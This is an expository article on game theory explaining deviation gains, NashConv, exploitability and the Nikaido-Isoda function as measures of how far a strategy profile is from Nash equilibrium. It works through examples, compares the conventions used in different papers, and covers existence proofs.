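# Exploitability, Nikaido-Isoda and NashConv: measuring how far a strategy profile is from Nash equilibrium

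## Normal-form games and the gain from deviating alone

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player of a game, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Exploitability and NashConv turn this yes-or-no condition into a number that is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The Nikaido-Isoda function is an older construction that leads to the same kind of number. Game theorists, and researchers who train programs to play games, use these measures to compare imperfect solutions, guide a search towards an equilibrium, and judge whether a learning process has reached one. The measures are all based on how much each player would gain by switching to its best available strategy while everyone else's strategy stays the same.

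### Players, payoffs and mixed strategies

The measures are easiest to state for a normal-form game, in which each player picks one action without seeing what the others pick. The game consists of n players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i that assigns a number to every combination of actions. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other in a country with no traffic rules. Each driver keeps left or right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. In each cell below, the first number is the row driver's payoff and the second is the column driver's.

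| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Games that unfold over time or involve chance can also be written in normal form, though the result is usually far larger.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is a mixed strategy that gives one action probability 1. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random (Farina 2024, *Setting and equilibria*). A strategy profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists one mixed strategy per player, and x₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of everyone except player i.

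The players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. Player i's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs under those probabilities:

uᵢ(x) = Σ uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) · x₁(a₁) · x₂(a₂) ⋯ xₙ(aₙ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions and xⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that player j gives to action aⱼ. As a function of the whole profile this is a polynomial, since it multiplies different players' probabilities together. Now hold everyone except player i fixed. What remains is linear in player i's own probabilities:

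uᵢ(x) = Σ xᵢ(a) · uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over player i's own actions and uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) is what action a would earn, on average, against the others' strategies. So a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn. Nearly every elementary fact about the deviation gain follows from that one line.

### The deviation gain

A best response for player i is a strategy that maximises its expected payoff against x₋ᵢ. There may be many. If two actions tie for the highest payoff, every mixture of the two is a best response as well. The deviation gain is the difference between what a best response would earn and what the player earns now:

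εᵢ(x) = max over yᵢ of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x).

The maximum runs over all mixed strategies yᵢ, an infinite set, but it equals the maximum over the player's finite set of pure strategies. Because the payoff is linear in yᵢ, a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of pure-strategy payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used this step to reduce the test for equilibrium to a comparison among pure strategies.

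The gain is never negative, because the player's current strategy is itself one of the candidates in the maximum. It also has a second form, which helps with reading the number. Write b for the payoff of the best action. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

εᵢ(x) = Σ xᵢ(a) · (b − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)).

The gain is thus the average shortfall of the actions the player uses. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the gain is zero only if the player puts all its probability on best actions. If every player does this, nobody can improve alone and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, nobody can improve alone at an equilibrium, so every gain is zero. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) uses this as its working description of equilibrium, a profile x at which each εᵢ(x) = 0.

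Some authors call the same quantity regret. Farina uses the word for the advantage of one particular action over the current strategy, and the documentation of Gambit, a software library for solving games, uses it for a player's gain. Regret has a more common meaning in the study of repeated play, where it is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds by always playing the best single action in hindsight. The name "deviation gain" avoids confusion with that meaning.

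The gain is measured in units of payoff. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the gain, but multiplying them by 100 makes the gain 100 times larger. A gain of 0.1 is large in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 0.2 and trivial in one whose payoffs run into the thousands, so theoretical results usually assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### The two drivers at 0.75

Suppose each driver keeps left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. They both keep left with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both keep right with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Each driver's expected payoff is the sum, 0.625.

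If the other driver keeps going left with probability 0.75, going left for certain earns an expected 0.75, the chance that the other driver is also on the left. Going right for certain earns 0.25. The best response is to go left, which raises the driver's expected payoff from 0.625 to 0.75, a gain of 0.125. The game is symmetric, so the other driver's gain is also 0.125. The average-shortfall form gives the same answer. Left falls short of the best action by 0 and right by 0.5, and the driver goes right a quarter of the time, so the average shortfall is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

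The calculations above did not use an equilibrium of the game, though the equilibria are easy to list here. If the other driver keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q and keeping right earns 1 − q, so a driver is willing to mix only when q is one half. The game therefore has three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin.

The deviation gain also excludes what the players could gain by changing strategies together. If both drivers switched to the left at once, each would earn 1, an improvement of 0.375, but the deviation gain measures only what one driver can gain while the other's probability stays at 0.75.

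### Existence, and equilibrium up to ε

Every finite game has an equilibrium, so there is always one from which to measure a profile's distance. Nash (1950) proved this in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. He said that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in it is a best response to the other profile, and defined an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a profile exists.

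The 1951 proof is more elementary, and deviation gains appear in it directly. For each of player i's actions a, let rᵢ(a) be the amount by which a would beat the player's current expected payoff, or 0 if it would not. The largest of these surpluses is the deviation gain εᵢ(x). Nash defined a map that shifts probability towards the actions with a surplus:

new xᵢ(a) = (xᵢ(a) + rᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ rᵢ(b)),

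where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The map is continuous and turns profiles into profiles, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. At that profile every surplus must be zero. The reason is that each player uses at least one action that earns no more than its average, and that action has no surplus of its own. If any other action had one, the division would shrink the first action's probability and the profile would move. With no surpluses left, nobody has a profitable pure deviation, hence nobody has a profitable deviation at all.

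For the drivers at 0.75, left has a surplus of 0.125 and right has none. The map moves each driver's probability of going left from 0.75 to 0.875/1.125, about 0.778. Farina derives a formula for how much a player gains by taking this step alone: the sum of the squared surpluses, divided by one plus their sum. Here the gain is about 0.014, a small part of the 0.125 a driver could gain from the best deviation. The gain from the step is positive whenever the deviation gain is, which is another way to show that the fixed points of the map are exactly the equilibria.

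Because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, the players' gains can all reach their minimum of zero at the same profile. Anyone minimising these gains therefore knows the optimal value in advance, which is unusual in optimisation.

The standard notion of approximate equilibrium is the ε-Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone (εᵢ(x) ≤ ε for every player i). The drivers at 0.75 are in a 0.125-Nash equilibrium, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium for any larger ε. One argument for the notion is that players may not bother to change strategy for a tiny improvement. Another is that, for any ε above zero, there is an ε-Nash equilibrium whose probabilities are all multiples of some small fraction, so an algorithm can write one down exactly. However, ε does not measure how near the profile is to an exact equilibrium.

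Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, use "ε-Nash equilibrium" in a stricter sense, also called well-supported, which requires every action a player uses to have an expected payoff within ε of that player's best action. This limits the worst shortfall among the actions used, whereas the ordinary definition limits only the average. In the drivers' profile, each driver sometimes goes right, which falls 0.5 short of going left, so the profile meets the stricter definition only if ε is at least 0.5. Daskalakis and colleagues show how to turn a profile with small gains from deviating into a well-supported one in polynomial time, but the new ε shrinks only like the square root of the old one.

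### Why a number is wanted

One reason to measure the distance to an equilibrium is that computers cannot always produce an exact one. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but games with three or more players may not. Nash's 1951 paper includes a three-player poker game whose only equilibrium involves the square root of 321. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a much smaller game with three players, two actions each, and payoffs of 0, 1 or 2. In its only equilibrium, one player's first action has probability (7 − √13)/6, about 0.566. Any profile that stores these probabilities as finite decimals is not an equilibrium of that game, so at least one player can gain by deviating alone. Orzech and Rinard also construct games with four or more players whose only equilibrium has probabilities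 that no formula in ordinary arithmetic and roots can express.

Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, conclude from such examples that no finite algorithm computes an exact equilibrium in general. This is true if "compute" means writing out the probabilities using arithmetic and roots, but an algorithm can still identify them indirectly, as specific roots of polynomials. Daskalakis and colleagues mention general algebraic methods that do this, though not in polynomial time. The polynomials soon become unwieldy, and those for Orzech and Rinard's five-player game have degree 26. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that in practice even solvers called "exact" usually return an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε near machine rounding error, around 10⁻¹⁶.

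Computational hardness is a bigger obstacle than rounding. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game to a specified accuracy is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Few researchers expect a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. Rubinstein later showed that finding an approximate equilibrium remains hard for some constant ε above zero. Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are an exception because linear programming solves them efficiently.

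*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the best polynomial-time guarantee for two-player games in general. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its algorithm finds a profile in which neither player can gain more than about 0.30954, plus an arbitrarily small δ, by deviating alone. A player might therefore still gain nearly a third of the payoff range, which is more than the drivers at 0.75 could gain. Worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to typical games, and many algorithms without a guarantee often get much closer to equilibrium, but someone then has to check how close they got.

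The output can rarely be compared with a known equilibrium, because no equilibrium is known for most games of interest. Gemp and colleagues ran all seven applicable solvers from the Gambit library on a four-player Blotto game, a contest in which players divide their forces among several fields. Only brute-force enumeration of pure equilibria returned anything within an hour. When a game has several equilibria, as the drivers' game does, it is also unclear which one to compare against.

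Computing the deviation gains doesn't require the comparison, only the profile and the payoffs. To find each player's gain, one computes what every action earns against the others' strategies and subtracts the player's current payoff from the highest result. The work grows in proportion to the size of the payoff table, which holds n·mⁿ numbers for n players with m actions each. This is manageable for a small game but a serious obstacle for a large one, and beyond a certain size one can only sample from the table.

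Each player has a separate gain, and the gains can differ. If one driver always keeps left and the other keeps left with probability 0.75, the first has a gain of 0 and the second a gain of 0.25. To give the profile a single score, we need a rule for combining the gains, such as taking their sum, maximum or average.

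## Three ways to combine the players' gains, and what authors call them

The simplest rule is addition. NashConv is the sum of the players' deviation gains:

NashConv(x) = ε₁(x) + ε₂(x) + ⋯ + εₙ(x).

The maximum gain, maxᵢ εᵢ(x), is the largest gain of any player, and a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its maximum gain is at most ε. The average gain is NashConv divided by n, the number of players. "Gap" is a convenient word for any of the three measures.

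All three are zero at the equilibria and nowhere else. Away from equilibrium they can disagree, as two of the drivers' profiles show.

| Profile | Gains | Sum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep left with probability 0.75 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One always keeps left, the other with probability 0.75 | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The sum and the average are the same for both profiles. The maximum is twice as large in the second, where only one driver has an incentive to move.

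### Converting one measure into another

For every profile of every n-player game,

average ≤ maximum ≤ sum ≤ n × maximum.

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The second holds because the sum contains the largest gain and the other terms are zero or positive. The third holds because replacing each of the n gains with the largest one cannot lower the total. The third is the first multiplied by n, so both are equalities when all players have equal gains. The second is an equality when at most one player has anything to gain. The drivers' two profiles are examples of these two cases.

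The inequalities give the following conversions for a reported value v.

| Reported | Sum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum = v | v | v/n to v | v/n |
| Maximum = v | v to nv | v | v/n to v |
| Average = v | nv | v to nv | v |

The sum and the average can be converted into each other exactly, but converting either one to or from the maximum gives only a range, which widens with the number of players. For example, Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, reports a maximum gain of 0.0016 for a profile in a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small card game, so the sum of the three players' gains must lie between 0.0016 and 0.0048.

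In practice, the most important conversion is from a small average gain to a guarantee for every player. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, state that an ε-Nash equilibrium has an average gain of at most ε, but an average gain of at most ε guarantees only an nε-Nash equilibrium. The factor n is necessary even in two-player zero-sum games. In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 from the second if their coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. Suppose the first player always shows heads and the second tosses a fair coin. The first cannot improve, but the second could win every round by always showing tails, which would raise their expected payoff from 0 to 1. The average gain is 0.5, but the profile is not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1.

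Within a single game, the sum and the average rank profiles in the same order, since they differ by a constant factor. The maximum can reverse that order. With three players, gains of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 have a larger sum than gains of 0.3, 0 and 0, but a smaller maximum.

The measures also behave differently as the number of players grows. In a game with 100 players, the sum is 1 if each player could gain 0.01, although nobody has much reason to deviate. If only one player could gain anything, and that gain is 1, the average is just 0.01 despite that player's strong reason to deviate. The maximum is the natural choice for claims about stability, because a profile is unstable if even one player has enough to gain by deviating. The sum and the average describe the total incentive to deviate, and the average makes games of different sizes easier to compare. Some authors optimise one measure and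 report another. Ganzfried's algorithm, for example, reduces the sum because it is smoother, but Ganzfried evaluates the result by the maximum.

### How one word came to have several meanings

The name NashConv comes from a 2017 DeepMind paper by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They defined it as the sum of the players' gains and used it to evaluate agents trained on Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. They described the measure as common in poker research and noted that with two players it is called exploitability, but they also captioned a set of two-player and three-player NashConv curves "Exploitability". The sum is much older than the name. Gemp and colleagues list it under Nikaido-Isoda, after a 1955 paper, and give NashConv as a synonym.

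Ganzfried explains that "exploitability" traditionally applied only to two-player zero-sum games, where it measured how far a single strategy's worst-case payoff fell short of the value of the game. Because a profile has a gain for every player, authors who extended the term to profiles had to choose how to combine these gains, and they chose different ways.

Several recent papers use the sum. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, treat exploitability and NashConv as two names for it, and Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, also call it the Nikaido-Isoda potential. Martin and Sandholm still define an ε-equilibrium by the maximum, so their ε-equilibria can have an exploitability of up to nε in an n-player game. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) avoids this mismatch by using the sum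 to define an ε-Nash equilibrium too, which makes the condition stricter than usual. If two players can each gain 0.1, the profile is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium by the standard definition but only a 0.2-Nash equilibrium by this one.

Gemp and colleagues use "exploitability" to mean the maximum gain. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) does too, and also mentions "immediate regret" as a name for an individual player's gain. Ganzfried calls the maximum the standard metric and calls the sum either "NashD", a name from earlier work, or the "sum gap". The Gambit library calls the maximum gain "maximum regret" rather than exploitability.

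The average is the convention in OpenSpiel, a widely used open-source library of games and learning algorithms. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing published results with the library, defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. Fan and Farina use the same definition, as do Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for two-player zero-sum games. It is half the difference between the most the first player could earn against the second player's strategy and the least the first player's strategy could earn. This equals half the sum of the gains because the players' current payoffs cancel in a zero-sum game.

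| Source | Meaning of "exploitability" | Names for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues | Sum, with two players | NashConv |
| Martin and Sandholm | Sum | Exploitability, NashConv |
| Goktas and Greenwald | Sum | Exploitability, Nikaido-Isoda potential |
| Gemp and colleagues | Maximum | Nikaido-Isoda, NashConv |
| Ganzfried | Maximum | NashD, sum gap |
| *Nash without Numbers* | Maximum | |
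| *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* | Average | NashConv |
| Fan and Farina | Average | |
| Kim and Sandholm | Average | |

Papers by the same author can define exploitability differently. Sandholm co-wrote one paper that uses the sum and another that uses the average. One extra word can prevent the confusion. *Easy as ABCs* (2024), for example, calls the sum "total exploitability".

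### A factor of n between papers

Suppose one paper reports a NashConv of 0.06 for a three-player game and another reports an exploitability of 0.02 for the same game. If the second paper uses exploitability to mean the average gain, the two profiles are equally good by either measure, even though the second number is a third of the first. If it means the maximum gain, the second profile's NashConv could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, so by that measure the profile is at least as good as the first and possibly three times better.

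Software can introduce the same factor of two. In *Source code for malib.utils.exploitability*, part of the multi-agent learning library MALib, Wan (2021) names a function "measure_exploitability" although it returns NashConv. The function gets this value from OpenSpiel, whose own exploitability is half as large for two players. If a researcher plots MALib's output for a new method as exploitability, next to a published curve that follows OpenSpiel's definition, the new method will look twice as exploitable as it is. The function also returns each player's gain, and publishing those gains would let readers compute whichever measure they want.

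In poker, units make the problem worse. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) tested an agent on Leduc poker against opponents of varying weakness. They halved OpenSpiel's NashConv to get what they call "per-player exploitability". Their most exploitable opponent, which raises far too often, has an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard bet size). By their conversion, NashConv is 2.52 when both seats play that strategy. Many poker papers instead use milliblinds, or thousandths of a big blind, so the same strategy could also be reported as 1,260 or 2,520. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* used results from papers that differed in both ways. Some reported exploitability, others NashConv, and some used milliblinds per hand. Where no table of results was available, the values were read off published graphs.

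The factor doesn't matter when every method in a comparison uses the same definition. Fan and Farina report that their training method lowers exploitability by more than 15% relative to tuned baselines, and the percentage would be the same for NashConv. Convergence rates are also unaffected, since dividing a curve by n moves it down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Comparing levels across papers is riskier because, with two players, using the sum instead of the average doubles the value, a much larger difference than a 15% improvement.

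When the definition is unclear but the code is available, running the code on two profiles of rock-paper-scissors shows whether it computes the sum, the maximum or the average of the players' gains. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper. If one always chooses rock and the other always chooses paper, the first could gain 2 by switching to scissors and the second could gain nothing. The sum is 2 for both profiles, the average is 1 for both, and the maximum is 1 for the first profile and 2 for the second.

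### Changes to the payoffs that leave the gains alone

Some changes to a game's payoffs have no effect on any of the measures. If player i receives an extra amount c(a₋ᵢ) that depends only on the other players' actions, its expected payoff changes by the same amount whichever strategy it chooses. The deviation gain is the difference between two such payoffs, so the extra amount cancels.

In the drivers' game, suppose someone pays the first driver 5 whenever the second keeps left. When each keeps left with probability 0.75, the first driver's expected payoff rises by 3.75, from 0.625 to 4.375. The payoff from always keeping left also rises by 3.75, from 0.75 to 4.5, so the gain is still 0.125.

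*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent, and credits Candogan and colleagues (2011) with identifying the extra term as the "nonstrategic component" of a game. Strategically equivalent games have the same best responses and the same equilibria, but the payoffs at those equilibria can differ. Before the change, the first driver earned 1 whether both drivers kept left or both kept right. After it, the same two equilibria pay that driver 6 and 1, but the gap is still zero at both. A small gap therefore shows that players have little to gain by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't show that their payoffs are high.

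### Changes of scale

Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number s also leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it multiplies that player's gain by s. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, combine this change with the previous one to simplify games. A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, but the gains at every profile depend on only four numbers, which are each player's advantage from the first action over the second against each of the opponent's two actions. Marris and colleagues show that, apart from trivial games, two numbers determine the equilibria. The other two are the players' scales, which affect the gap but not the equilibria.

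Scaling everyone's payoffs by the same factor scales every gap by that factor and leaves the ranking of profiles unchanged, but scaling only one player's payoffs can reverse the ranking. For example, if the two players' gains are 0.1 and 0.3 at profile A, and 0.2 and 0.1 at profile B, the sums are 0.4 and 0.3, so B looks closer to equilibrium. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by 10 changes the gains to 1 and 0.3 at A, and 2 and 0.1 at B. The sums are now 1.3 and 2.1, so A looks closer, although the equilibria, the best responses and the two profiles haven't changed. The rankings by average and by maximum also reverse. The maximum is 0.3 at A and 0.2 at B before the scaling, and 1 at A and 2 at B after it.

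A scores at least as well as B under every such change exactly when no player has a larger gain at A than at B. If even one player does, making that player's scale large enough makes A score worse. Any other ranking depends on how much one player's unit of payoff counts against another's. When all payoffs are in chips or money, the players have an obvious common unit. But when payoffs represent each player's preferences, as in much of economics, each player's unit is arbitrary and the theory gives no way to convert between them.

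### Normalising to the range from 0 to 1

A common remedy is to rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, as Gemp and colleagues assume. For each player, one subtracts that player's lowest payoff and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. A gain then becomes a fraction of the player's payoff range. No gain can exceed 1, so the maximum and the average are at most 1, and the sum over n players is at most n. The results also no longer depend on the payoffs' units, such as dollars or cents.

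The rescaling has to be of this linear kind. Tewolde (2021) proved in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that, among transformations that change each player's payoffs separately, only positive affine ones, which multiply by a positive constant and add another term, preserve the equilibria of every game. Taking square roots can change a best response. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, an action that yields 0 or 9 averages 4.5 and beats one that always yields 4. After square roots, the first action averages 1.5 and the second yields 2. Researchers who compress or clip large payoffs to make training easier therefore measure the gap in a different game.

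Even linear normalisation has several problems, one of which is that the payoff range can depend on things that don't affect the gains. With the extra 5, the first driver's payoffs run from 0 to 6, so normalising turns the gain of 0.125 into about 0.021, although the game is strategically equivalent to the original, where the normalised gain is 0.125. One could instead divide by the most that a player's own choice can change its payoff while the others' actions stay fixed. That figure is 1 with or without the extra payment, so the normalised gain is 0.125 in both games.

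A terrible action that nobody uses would distort both versions. If the first driver could also steer into a ditch, for a payoff of −99, the largest difference between two payoffs would be 100, and normalising would reduce the gain of 0.125 to 0.00125. The profile would then meet a threshold such as "a gap below 0.01", which it doesn't meet without the ditch in the table.

Normalisation also changes the constant in formulas for zero-sum games. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* computes exploitability by adding the two players' best-response payoffs, which works because their current payoffs add up to zero. After both players' payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their current payoffs add up to 1. In normalised matching pennies, each player's best response at equilibrium earns one half, so the formula returns 1 for an exact equilibrium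 unless one subtracts the constant 1. With three or more players whose payoff ranges differ, normalising each player's payoffs separately can make the total vary, and one then has to subtract each player's current payoff.

Normalisation also does not establish how much one player's gain is worth relative to another's. It counts each player's full range equally, even if one player could lose a fortune and another only a few pennies.

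## The Nikaido-Isoda function

NashConv depends only on the current profile, because its definition already contains every player's best response. The Nikaido-Isoda function leaves the deviations open. It takes two profiles, the current one x and a profile y that lists one proposed deviation per player:

ψ(x, y) = Σ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)],

where the sum runs over the players. Each term is what player i would gain by moving alone from xᵢ to yᵢ, and it is negative if the move is a bad one. If y = x nobody moves, so ψ(x, x) = 0.

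In a normal-form game, uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is linear in player i's own probabilities, so ψ is linear in y. For the two drivers who each keep left with probability 0.75, going left pays 0.5 more than going right. If y₁ and y₂ are their proposed probabilities of keeping left,

ψ(x, y) = 0.5(y₁ − 0.75) + 0.5(y₂ − 0.75).

This runs from −0.75, when both proposals are to go right, to 0.25, when both are to go left.

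The maximum over y is easy to find because yᵢ appears only in player i's term. One can maximise each term separately, and the best choice of yᵢ is a best response to x₋ᵢ. Each term then equals the deviation gain εᵢ(x), so

V(x) = max over y of ψ(x, y) = ε₁(x) + ⋯ + εₙ(x) = NashConv(x).

Although y has the form of a profile, ψ does not use the payoffs from playing y. Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, warn against reading V as the total improvement if everyone moved to a best response at once. Suppose one driver always keeps left and the other always keeps right. Each could gain 1 by switching sides alone, so V is 2. If both switch, they still don't match and gain nothing.

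The roles of x and y are not interchangeable either. If x is an equilibrium, ψ(x, y) is at most zero for every y. Berridge and Krawczyk's *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria* states that ψ is also never positive when y is an equilibrium, but the drivers are a counterexample. If x is the drivers at 0.75 and y is the equilibrium "both keep left", ψ is 0.25.

The literature uses the name "Nikaido-Isoda function" for both ψ and V. *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function* (Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha, 2019) uses it for the maximised value, as Gemp and colleagues do. Martin and Sandholm reserve it for the two-argument function, which *Noncooperative Convex Games* (Flam and Ruszczynski, 1994) calls the "Ky Fan function". In much of this literature, players minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs, which reverses the order of subtraction in each term.

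### The 1955 existence proof

Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, used a function of this kind to prove that every convex game has an equilibrium. In a convex game, each player's strategy set is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains every weighted average of its points). Each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own strategy. A finite game with mixed strategies meets these conditions, since each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy and therefore concave. Many games that Nash's theorem does not cover also meet them, such as one in which each firm chooses how much to produce, up to some limit.

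Marchi, in *Another Note on Simple Stable Points in Topological Linear Spaces*, reproduces the proof. In terms of ψ, it goes as follows.

1. Suppose the game has no equilibrium. Then for every profile x, some y makes ψ(x, y) positive.
2. For a fixed y, consider all the profiles x at which ψ(x, y) is positive. By continuity this set is open. The sets for all possible y together cover the whole space of profiles, and because that space is compact, finitely many of them already cover it. Call the corresponding deviations y¹, …, yᵏ.
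3. Give each yʲ the weight pⱼ(x) = max(0, ψ(x, yʲ)). At every x at least one weight is positive.
4. Map x to the weighted average Σ pⱼ(x)yʲ / Σ pⱼ(x). The map is continuous and sends the set of all averages of y¹, …, yᵏ into itself, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point x̄.
5. At x̄, every yʲ with a positive weight has ψ(x̄, yʲ) > 0, and x̄ is an average of those yʲ. Since ψ is concave in y, ψ(x̄, x̄) is at least the average of those positive values. But ψ(x̄, x̄) is zero, which is a contradiction.

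So some profile x has ψ(x, y) ≤ 0 for every y. To see that x is an equilibrium, let y differ from x only in player i's strategy. The other players' terms are then zero, and the inequality becomes uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x).

The weights pⱼ play the same role as the surpluses in Nash's 1951 proof, which requires a finite list of actions. Nikaidô and Isoda average whole profiles instead, and compactness guarantees that finitely many profiles are enough. Marchi's version also shows that the proof requires less continuity than the definition of a convex game. Each payoff must be continuous in the other players' strategies, but only the sum of the payoffs must be continuous in the whole profile.

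### Ky Fan's inequality

The first five steps of the proof use nothing about games except that ψ is zero when y = x, continuous in x and concave in y. Ky Fan's inequality, from 1972, is the general statement. Let f(x, y) be a function of two points in the same compact convex set. Suppose f is lower semicontinuous in x (it may jump down at a point but not up) and quasi-concave in y (for any level c, the points y with f(x, y) ≥ c form a convex set). Then some x̄ satisfies

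f(x̄, y) ≤ sup over x of f(x, x), for every y.

With f = ψ the right-hand side is zero, and x̄ is an equilibrium.

Quasi-concavity is enough for step 5, because the deviations y with ψ(x̄, y) > 0 then form a convex set. Their average x̄ belongs to that set, again giving ψ(x̄, x̄) > 0. Friedman proved in 1977 that an equilibrium exists when players' payoffs are only quasi-concave, as Kim and Lee (2002) recount. The argument through ψ does not cover his theorem, because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave.

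In some games, ψ is convex in x as well as concave in y. Flam and Ruszczynski show that this holds in two-player zero-sum games, and in games with more players where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from zero-sum matrix games against each of the others. In the two-player case the current payoffs cancel, leaving ψ(x, y) = u₁(y₁, x₂) + u₂(x₁, y₂), which is linear in x. V is then a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Flam and Ruszczynski prove that x is an equilibrium of such a game exactly when (x, x) is a saddle point of ψ, meaning that changing y cannot raise ψ above zero and changing x cannot lower it below zero. In the drivers' game, ψ is not convex in x, since V is zero when both toss a fair coin and zero when both keep left, but 0.25 at the profile halfway between.

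### Subtracting a penalty for distance

V has kinks where a player's best actions tie. For example, the first driver's best response earns the larger of q and 1 − q, where q is the second driver's probability of keeping left, and this maximum has a corner at q = 0.5. A player who mixes at an equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so V tends to have no derivative at the mixed equilibria that a search is meant to find.

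von Heusinger and Kanzow (2006), in *Optimization Reformulations of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem Using Nikaido-Isoda-Type Functions*, remove the kinks by penalising deviations that are far from the current profile. For a fixed α > 0, the regularised function and its maximised value are

ψ_α(x, y) = ψ(x, y) − (α/2)‖x − y‖², V_α(x) = max over y of ψ_α(x, y),

where ‖x − y‖² is the sum of squared differences between the two profiles' probabilities. Gürkan and Pang had earlier used the same device for ordinary games. Von Heusinger and Kanzow extended it to games in which players share constraints, where V_α can still have kinks. In ordinary games with differentiable payoffs it has none.

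The penalty makes ψ_α strictly concave in y. If two different deviations tied for the maximum, the point midway between them would do better than either, so the maximiser y_α(x) is unique. It also varies continuously with x. By Danskin's theorem, the derivative of V_α is then the derivative of ψ_α with respect to x, with y held fixed at y_α(x).

In a normal-form game one can write the maximiser down. Let gᵢ be the vector of payoffs uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) that player i's actions earn against the others. This is also the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to its own probabilities. Player i's part of the problem is to maximise gᵢ · yᵢ − (α/2)‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖², and completing the square turns this into minimising the distance from yᵢ to xᵢ + gᵢ/α. The answer is

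yᵢ = the point of the simplex nearest to xᵢ + gᵢ/α,

where the simplex is the set of probability distributions over the player's actions. In other words, each player takes a step of size 1/α along its payoff gradient and then projects the result back onto the simplex.

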